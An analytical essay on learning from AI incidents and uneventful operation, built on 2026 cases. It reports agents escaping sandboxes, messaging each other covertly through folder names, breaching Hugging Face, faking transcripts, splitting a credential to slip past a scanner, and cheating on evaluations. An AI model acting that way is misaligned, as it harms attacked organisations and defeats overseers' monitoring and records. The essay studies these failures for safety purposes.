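People are seldom this suspicious of a clean record. Before Challenger's last launch in 1986, the space shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew, a record that could not rule out a loss rate of about 12 percent. On several of those missions, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and NASA and its contractor gradually came to accept more damage as normal. On the 25th mission, launched in unusually cold weather, Challenger's O-rings failed and its seven crew members died.

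The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her 1996 book on the launch decision, named this process the normalisation of deviance: a departure from a standard gradually becomes the standard. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites her work as a reason for AI researchers to hunt for rare failures instead of trusting good averages. The process can happen without carelessness. The engineers she studied analysed the damage after each flight and had arguments for accepting it. Ale and colleagues explain why such departures last: people soon notice and stop the ones that cause accidents, so those that remain have been harmless so far. They compare this to putting off repainting a white storage tank with a little rust on it, until years later everyone is used to a brown tank.

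In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) gave participants an account of a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented the failure. Students and NASA staff rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed. In later experiments, participants who learned of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than participants who did not. The risk felt smaller to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds.

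*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports later experiments on decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took fewer precautions afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. These choices were hypothetical, and a drilling crew with money at stake may behave differently. But the finding suggests that organisations could encourage precautions simply by stating in near-miss reports how close the disaster came.

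In the precursor calculation, a 51st harmless escape raises the estimated rate of escapes and lowers, by the same proportion, the upper bound on the chance that an escape escalates. The bound on the risk of catastrophe therefore doesn't change. Anyone who feels safer because another escape ended well is overlooking the higher escape rate. Once replays have established the chance of escalation, the 51st escape raises the estimated risk, because the company's agents are getting out more often than it thought.

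Defenders of Safety-II can reply that NASA's managers only noted that earlier flights had ended well, which is not studying ordinary flights in Hollnagel's sense. Leveson's warning about overconfidence is aimed at the same habit. Studying the flights would have meant looking at what happened to the O-rings on every one. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers who wanted to postpone it could show the flights with O-ring damage, but these had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. The undamaged flights were needed to see this difference, just as the 990 uneventful releases were needed to assess the reviewers' shortcut.

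This is a good reply, but it has two limits. First, as with Leveson's nurse, the ordinary cases became useful only once somebody knew what to look for, which here was temperature. Second, observers' standards drift along with everyone else's, so they need a standard written down before the drift began. For the O-rings it was the original design, and for the AI company it might be a limit on sandbox escapes that it set before it had seen any.

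A disaster can also come from a combination of conditions that each look fine alone. In 1977, two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife. Ale and colleagues list the conditions that combined there: a diversion to a small airfield, a pilot and co-pilot with very different experience, a controller with limited English, and a take-off in poor visibility. Each was routine and could pass for intelligent coping. Even so, the remedy they propose draws heavily on ordinary operation. They want operators to record all the relevant conditions of normal and abnormal running, model them together, and look for dangerous combinations that have not yet occurred. Projects on British railways and in a chemical plant were attempting this when they wrote. AI companies are well placed to try it because their agents already leave logs.

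### Prevention first, or recovery?

Some people think that catastrophic AI risk leaves little room for learning from operation. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examine the published safety frameworks of five AI companies. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superhuman AI with present knowledge, but the views are their own. They compare developing advanced AI to walking into a minefield, where people have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they cannot yet detect. They find that the frameworks make some attempt at the first, less at the second and almost none at the third. They argue that "We have addressed all the pathways we know of" is a much weaker claim than having addressed all the important ones.

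Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including risk from paths nobody has thought of, and to stop when it exceeds the benefits. They accept that any figure for unimagined paths is a guess, but want it in writing so that others can dispute it. The precursor calculation supports them on this, because leaving out the unknown paths amounts to guessing that their risk is zero, which alone lowers the bound from 3 per million to 5 per 100 million.

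Ale and colleagues call the precautionary approach probably the most expensive of those they compare, because people forgo whatever the activity would have brought and can never prove that the harm would have come. Prevention also relies heavily on redundancy, which can fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that the confidence needed to rule out an existential event would require strong, independent layers of defence as well as a design that makes the event less likely. Three barriers that each fail once in 1,000 times would all fail together once in a billion, but only if their failures are independent. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues recall that Challenger's joints had a second O-ring in case the first one failed. The failure of the first led to the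 failure of the second, and trust in the spare had helped persuade managers to launch in the cold. An AI company that uses one copy of its model to watch another may also be trusting a backup whose failures aren't independent. Leveson and her colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe.

Others put more weight on what happens after prevention fails. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible, and plans a response to the costly ones. If control is lost by accident, for example because many agents interact faster than people can follow, he proposes automatic circuit breakers, like trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. If a system resists, the authorities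 would escalate in steps, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks, data centres and, at the extreme, power supplies.

Where recovery would be impossible, Gruetzemacher wants to make it possible before a catastrophe happens. His examples include a physical power-plant shutdown that only humans can operate and hardware that stops autonomous machines from acting without cryptographic authorisation. He calls this resilience, but an engineer in Leveson's tradition would call it designing against a hazard. So the two camps agree on how to handle irreversible outcomes, and differ mostly on how many outcomes are irreversible and whether development should continue while someone builds the defences.

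The clean record of recovery plans is also uninformative, because nobody has ever had to use one against an AI system out of control. Drills can provide a little evidence. If a company cuts off its agents in 300 realistic drills without a failure, the rule of three puts the chance of failure in similar situations at no more than 1 percent. That estimate doesn't cover an agent that works against the cut-off. Gruetzemacher expects such a system to adapt and perhaps leave dormant copies of itself behind.

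## What have investigations of AI failures taught?

OpenAI came close to needing a recovery plan of this kind in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, hundreds of its AI agents got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI took nine days to find out. OpenAI and an outside team published separate investigations in August. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, meanwhile searched its own records and found that its agents had also broken into other organisations.

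### The breach of Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to get a secret string, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents had no direct internet access and each was supposed to work alone, but they could all install software from a shared internal store. Many of them also had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

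On 8 July, agents got onto the internet through a flaw in the software store. Others noticed traces of fellow agents' activity there and began leaving messages in folder names. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 agents joined an attack that used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to take over parts of its systems and copy private code.

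Hugging Face did several things right. It caught the intrusion, shut the agents out on 13 July and replaced stolen credentials. On 16 July it published what had happened, without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It is unclear how much of this success to credit to the lockout, though, because METR found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know.

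On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, in a separate chain of events, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were attacking the company's internal systems. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its records of the attack included the address of OpenAI's software store. Without those records, OpenAI would have had much more trouble connecting the agents to the breach.

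### The warnings before the breach

Agents had been leaving each other messages in the store since 12 May, and by 26 May they had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue.

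On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the store's maker. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt store. The next day agents reached the internet again by another route.

The repair of 5 and 6 July was competent "find and fix" work, in which the responders found a flaw and removed it within two days. But the agents still had impossible tasks, long running times and a shared store, so they looked for another flaw and found one. Leveson objects to fixing causes one at a time for this reason. If the responders had followed the National Patient Safety Foundation's guide to root cause analysis, they would also have asked why the agents were attacking the store at all. That might have taken weeks, but OpenAI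 restarted the tests after two days.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI agrees that some of them could have prompted an earlier response, but says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time, which is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts its staff looked into and rightly closed. The decision of 27 June was a poor one if there were only three such alerts, but an ordinary one that turned out badly if there were thousands. We cannot tell which from incident reports alone, just as we could not conclude from nine bad releases that the reviewers' shortcut was a bad one.

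### What OpenAI learned about its own training

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the actions and written reasoning of its agents in millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that training had rewarded the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when it completes a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way into where the original was stored, copied it exactly, and got the reward. In one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, out-of-bounds probing of this kind became more common over time. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, increased sharply.

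Reinforcement learning is a mechanical form of learning from success, and here it went wrong in the way Leveson warns about. The runs had scored well on the only measure that counted, so the model learned to do more of what it had done in them, though nobody had checked closely enough how it had succeeded.

OpenAI's most useful finding about the test itself depended on a comparison with ordinary tasks. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

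### What an outside team added

METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

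METR's account of the motive differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI describes agents that went to Hugging Face to find the solutions. METR found that, within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret string for any task. They didn't submit the strings because a published paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got the string by the wrong method. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have just submitted their strings.

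METR's account seems better supported because it explains why agents that could already produce the answers kept going. The difference also matters for prevention, because a company that blames the theft of answers will lock them up, while agents trying to learn how they will be graded have a reason to break into anything connected with grading. Both accounts fit a Hugging Face employee's statement to Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

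The team also found that agents had learned to falsify their transcripts, making them show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of the transcripts contained such fakes, all apparently small trials. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. This matters for any later investigation because transcripts are its main evidence.

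OpenAI chose the inquiry's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove anything not already public, though METR says the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. The agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had responded, so nobody independent has checked the account of the missed warnings. The investigators also write that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. Airlines' promise not to punish the pilots they observe serves a similar purpose, but those pilots don't edit the observers' notes.

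The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, do most of the reading. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's analysis did not make the deception clear. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to it.

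### Anthropic's uneventful runs

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs that had until then counted as ordinary operation.

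In each case Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, another defence that worked. An internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

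In July Anthropic said all this was closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had described the outside world as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the most recent model had decided to stop.

By September more work had undermined both judgements. In a longer assessment, Anthropic used resampling, which restarts the model from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes with the evidence edited, to see whether it acts differently. Air accident investigators cannot do this with a pilot. When the researchers gave Mythos 5 stronger hints that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that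 the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that it had itself relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The research model stopped its attack in the original run, but when the researchers resampled, it kept attacking on most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck. Someone reviewing notable successes who relied on the original transcript alone would have credited the model with sound judgement. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearer statement of which systems were in scope might have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but perhaps not the one involving Mythos 5.

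The first search had also missed some transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, which has agreed to investigate independently, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incidents as serious.

### How long the failures stayed hidden

| What happened in 2026 | Began | Company found out | Delay |
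|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August or soon after | at least six months |
| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July | April | 24 July | about three months |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | six to eleven weeks |
| OpenAI agents left each other messages in the software store | 12 May | around 26 May | two weeks |
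| OpenAI agents took control of the software store | 26 June | 5 July | nine days |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | nine days |

Most of the shorter delays ended when something broke or set off an alarm. OpenAI learned that agents controlled its store because the store crashed, and it learned about Hugging Face after an alert about another attack. Anthropic's incidents set off no alarm at the company, and the two affected organisations it could reach at first had not noticed them either. Anthropic calls its July review proactive, but in a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure and sees no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

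Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic looked through runs that nobody had complained about, and it did so because another company's failure had shown it what to look for.

The table also understates the problem because it can include only failures that somebody found. A missing safeguard may cause no incident and last even longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in safeguards that lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

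### A report with a denominator

Most incident reports describe what went wrong without saying how often the same work went right. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported both. On 4 August it said that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's cybersecurity tests. The model had internet access by design, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions is probably between 4 and 15 percent.

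Anthropic's rate is much lower, at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but the two rates aren't comparable because Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations while the institute counted unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's total also includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, even though in many it had no reason to try. A denominator is useful only if it counts the occasions on which the failure could have happened, so dividing Anthropic's seven known runs by 481 million transcripts would give an even lower and less meaningful rate.

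### What researchers want from incident reports

After the Hugging Face breach, METR set out what an independent investigation of agent misbehaviour should establish. As The Decoder summarises it, investigators should report which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. They should examine how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then look for the causes in training and judge whether the company's remedies would address them. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing a narrower account first.

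METR's inquiry at OpenAI was narrow. It covered the agents' conduct in detail but left the causes in training and the remedies to the company. Those are the parts of a root cause analysis that prevent the next incident, and the parts where a company has the most reason to judge itself leniently. A public board with legal powers, like those that investigate air crashes, could demand the evidence without negotiating over scope. It would still need people who understand how the models were trained, and most of them work for AI companies.

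METR (2026) proposes two scales for comparing incidents. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and deceptiveness measures what it did to avoid detection. Neither depends on how much damage followed, so an agent that escapes and does no harm can score as high as one that wrecks a company. This would help counter the tendency, found by Dillon and Tinsley, to judge near misses almost as favorably as successes. But the scales can't replace a measure of severity, because the public also needs to know how much harm an incident did.

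Anthropic and OpenAI have also made some promises about reporting, under criteria each company sets itself. Anthropic says it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviours its staff must escalate, including attempts to cross boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

### Have the changes made anything safer?

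OpenAI removed the software store from the affected research environment, cut back outbound network access and put risky agents in stronger sandboxes. These would count as strong actions under the National Patient Safety Foundation's guide. OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning. Staff are supposed to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from the monitors is false. That reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It resumed them after setting new rules for outside testers, and it is moving 150 product engineers to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

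The evidence that these changes work comes from the companies and mostly concerns past incidents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so this is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on its own cases, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written argument that its surroundings were simulated.

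Anthropic's newer models behave better in a simulated version of that incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world because the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. That tendency had been declining across its models for some time, so the investigation may have contributed little to the improvement.

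Better evidence is feasible because misbehaviour in these tests is far more common than airline accidents. If 8 percent of runs contain unsanctioned actions, comparing about 550 runs before a change with 550 after it would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 4 percent. An outside body would have to count the runs with unsanctioned actions, using tests that the company had not used to design the change.

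Such a trial would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that have already been discovered. Few cases are known, most arose in cybersecurity tests with safeguards off, and in all of them the companies were still able to investigate. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last.

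## What can AI organisations learn from operation that looks ordinary?

The runs in which Claude broke into real organisations counted as ordinary operation in Anthropic's records until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic has since encouraged other AI laboratories to search their own transcripts. People doing such a search look for a fault they already have in mind. Hollnagel would also want to know how the work usually goes well, which in an AI organisation means studying both the staff and the AI agents. Agents leave long records and staff leave few, but staff can explain what they did and usually know what a rule is for. A model's explanation of its own actions can be wrong, and its workaround may complete the task but defeat the purpose of the rule.

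### How evaluators get their tests done

Suppose an observer spends a few weeks at the imaginary company with the evaluators, who test each model before release. The release date is fixed, the new model arrives four days late, and the full set of tests takes a week. The evaluators might run the slowest tests on an earlier version and assume the results carry over, or give the model fewer attempts at each task. The observer would ask how they decide which results carry over, and whether anyone checks those decisions afterwards.

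The observer would also want to know who notices a bad configuration. Anthropic explained in August that the fault in the three incidents it reported in July was inside a third party's test environment. Perhaps one engineer at the imaginary company always tries to load a web page from inside a new environment before she starts. If she does this on her own initiative, the company depends on her without knowing it and will lose the check when she changes jobs.

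Some faults cause no visible problem that would prompt anyone to investigate. During the eleven months when some of Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off, contractors had 133 million chats with its models, according to The Next Web. Each chat presumably looked normal to the contractor.

Evaluators also skip checks. They may skip one because a later check catches the same faults, which is a good reason as long as the later check still runs. Or they may skip it because it has found nothing for a year, which is how the drift Rasmussen described begins. The records look the same either way, so the observer has to ask the evaluators why they skipped the check.

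### Why technology companies rarely look

Hochstein wrote on Surfing Complexity in April that he knows of no technology firm whose reliability group studies uneventful work, though some may do it without writing about it. He gave several reasons. Organisations have limited attention, which goes to incidents because they are troubling, and when every indicator is green, managers focus on other things. Engineers mostly work alone at a computer, so an observer has little to watch. Firms have no public examples to copy. Even the engineers who share Hollnagel's outlook mostly try to improve incident reviews, which Hochstein thinks is probably the best route for now.

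A commenter on the post added that successful work in software goes unrecorded. If an engineer notices something odd and fixes it, nobody writes down the outage this prevented. Incident reports usually have a space for what went well, but the commenter said nobody fills it in seriously. It would be better to ask what the on-call engineer already knew that let them fix the problem in eight minutes.

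Hochstein suspects that interviews are the best source of information. The Swedish nurses found it hard to describe what had gone well, so an interviewer should probably bring the log of one test and ask the evaluator to go through it.

Anthropic (2025) comes closest to a counterexample. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of their work with Claude Code, its coding agent. The study was about productivity and working life, but some findings bear on safety. More than half of respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude, and engineers mainly handed over tasks whose results they could easily check. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

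Some staff worried about losing the skills they need to supervise Claude, and a few did some tasks without it to stay in practice. Safety-II investigators look for this sort of adaptation. A manager who knew about it could set aside time for everyone to do the same.

The study also found that staff now ask Claude questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee put the share at 80 to 90 percent. If evaluators catch bad configurations partly by asking each other about them, the company may be losing a defence that nobody designed, though the study did not look into this.

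Supervision was changing quickly too. Between February and August 2025, the longest chain of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and human messages fell by a third. This could reflect well-earned trust or a drift into lax supervision, and we can't tell which from a productivity study.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* would not work well for questions about skipped checks, because it begins by asking for the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have given flattering answers, and that people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to reply. Airlines get honest observations by promising not to discipline the crews. An AI company would need to make a similar promise and preferably use an outside interviewer. No AI laboratory appears to have published such a study of its safety testers.

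### What logs make possible

The British researchers who studied hospital wards had to observe them in person for 60 hours or more. An AI company can go back to any run it has logged, including runs from before anyone thought of the question, and count how often a habit occurs across all of them. It can also resample a run, as Anthropic did after its incidents, whereas a hospital cannot treat the same patient again with a different number of nurses on duty.

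AI companies already do some routine review. A risk report Anthropic issued in early 2026 lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, monitoring of proposed code changes, and informal monitoring during ordinary internal use. NDTV reported that internal pilot use revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes sought login credentials aggressively.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a fuller account. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods and let some of its staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one task, it was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and submitted the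 results on GitHub. In another task, a security scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them together only when the program ran.

OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such failures. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also built a monitor that checks the whole run instead of each action alone, and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

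This is a good example of learning from internal use, but almost all of the learning came from failures. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions the model ran, so a reader can't tell whether it got round a restriction in one session in ten or one in ten thousand. A reassuring report also covers only the operation that the company was watching. The post appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI found out about the breach of Hugging Face, which came from a test with some of the usual safeguards off.

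In one of the misses that OpenAI judged minor, the model's commands were hanging, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its part of the computing cluster. The command timed out and never ran. OpenAI may have judged the miss minor because the command would have done little damage, or because it did none. The second reason would be the same mistake that Dillon and Tinsley's participants made about near misses.

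The largest published study of ordinary agent use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. About 73 percent of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

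The two studies are hard to combine. Anthropic could not link its customers' tool calls into longer sequences, so it had to classify each call separately. OpenAI's main lesson was that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not, as with the split credential. A study of single calls would probably have classified the pieces of that credential as routine programming.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, which asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file unless the user turns this off. New users let it run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different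 way.

That may be right, but users' reasons for interrupting make it less convincing. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). None of the five most common reasons was that the user had seen something dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* offers another explanation, "approval fatigue", in which people who have to click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. The usage data alone can't show which explanation matters more. The company could find out by planting a harmful action in a practice session and counting how many users stop it.

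### When a workaround succeeds

Safety-II advises organisations to find and strengthen the adaptations that make work succeed. For example, a nurse whose scanner will not read a patient's wristband may ask for the patient's name and date of birth instead. She departs from the procedure but keeps to its purpose of giving the right drug to the right patient. She can do this because she knows why the rule exists, and she has reason to be careful because she will have to answer for a mistake. Such workarounds sometimes go wrong, as Leveson's case of the omitted drug shows, but they usually serve the patient.

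When OpenAI's model found a hole in its sandbox, it defeated the sandbox's only purpose. Judged by its results, though, the episode was a notable success, because the model had invented a better way to train a small language model, and six later record-setting entries to the benchmark credited its unauthorised submission. An investigator who collected successes to learn how to get more of them would have ranked this episode near the top.

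METR (2026) ran into the same difficulty when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would take, and estimates its time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

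The time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the test may be partly at fault.

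The gap shows how much the Safety-II advice depends on someone deciding what counts as going right. Hospital staff mostly agree on this without discussing it. With an agent, a reviewer has to read how it reached the goal. Better models still need this review. In April, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions, but added that it sometimes took "concerning actions to work around obstacles".

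Resilience engineers do not generally trust machines as they trust nurses. In the slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) warns that agents can be "strong and wrong" and describes the present course as a race towards "safety and systems engineering malpractice". He borrows the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 idea of a literal-minded machine, which does what would be right in the world it has modelled but can't tell whether it is in that world. Claude Mythos 5 partly fits this description because it treated a real software registry as a simulated one. Anthropic later found that the model's reasoning leaned towards continuing the task, which is more worrying because a merely literal-minded machine would be as likely to err towards caution.

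Woods does want to learn from work that goes well, and he focuses on how people and machines work together. He proposes studying how automation both helped and hindered during an incident, and how engineers handle the steady stream of problems that could become outages but don't. He cites a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, in which automated systems sometimes hid the faults of other automated systems, and flight crews were central to recovery because they could change which systems were in control. An AI company could similarly study how its staff notice that an agent is going wrong and correct it.

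Some of the agents' own adaptations are worth strengthening too. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Still, asking keeps the user in charge. A sensible rule would be to reinforce a habit only after someone has read how it works in several runs and concluded that the user would have approved each step.

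### Comparing each incident with uneventful runs

The company can't read a million transcripts to compare its incidents with its uneventful runs, but it can use the case-control method from medicine, in which researchers compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't.

Reviewers could compare each of the 50 sandbox escapes in a million runs from the earlier precursor calculation with four uneventful runs of the same kind of task, by the same version of the model, with the same tools and in the same week. Matching keeps them from finding only that escapes happen in hacking tests. But they must not match on anything they suspect of causing escapes. If they paired escapes on impossible tasks with uneventful runs on impossible tasks, they could not see whether impossibility had any effect.

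The reviewers then read all 250 transcripts with the same questions in mind. Software can cut off each transcript before the point where an escape might have happened, so that knowing how it ended doesn't influence the reviewers. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the reviewers found | 50 escapes | 200 uneventful runs | Approximate risk of escape compared with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
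| Agent installed software from a shared store | 45 (90%) | 180 (90%) | the same |
| Task was impossible | 30 (60%) | 20 (10%) | 13.5 times as high |
| Agent asked the user a question first | 5 (10%) | 60 (30%) | about a quarter |

The last column is the odds in the escapes divided by the odds in the uneventful runs. For impossible tasks, that is (30 ÷ 20) ÷ (20 ÷ 180) = 13.5. Because escapes are rare, this is close to the ratio of the risks. A full analysis would compare each escape with its own four uneventful runs, but the pooled figures are enough to show the idea.

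An investigator who read only the escapes would see that the agent installed software in nine out of ten of them. The investigator might then forbid installing software, which would hinder the agents without making escapes rarer. The impossible tasks would stand out as a likely cause. Asking the user questions probably protects against escapes, but no investigator could recognise this from the incidents alone, because the agent asked questions in only five of them.

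Four uneventful runs per escape is a reasonable number. The uncertainty in the comparison depends roughly on 1 ÷ (number of escapes) + 1 ÷ (number of uneventful runs). With 50 escapes, the sum is 0.04 for 50 uneventful runs, 0.025 for 200 and 0.021 for 1,000, so the reviewers gain little by reading more than 200.

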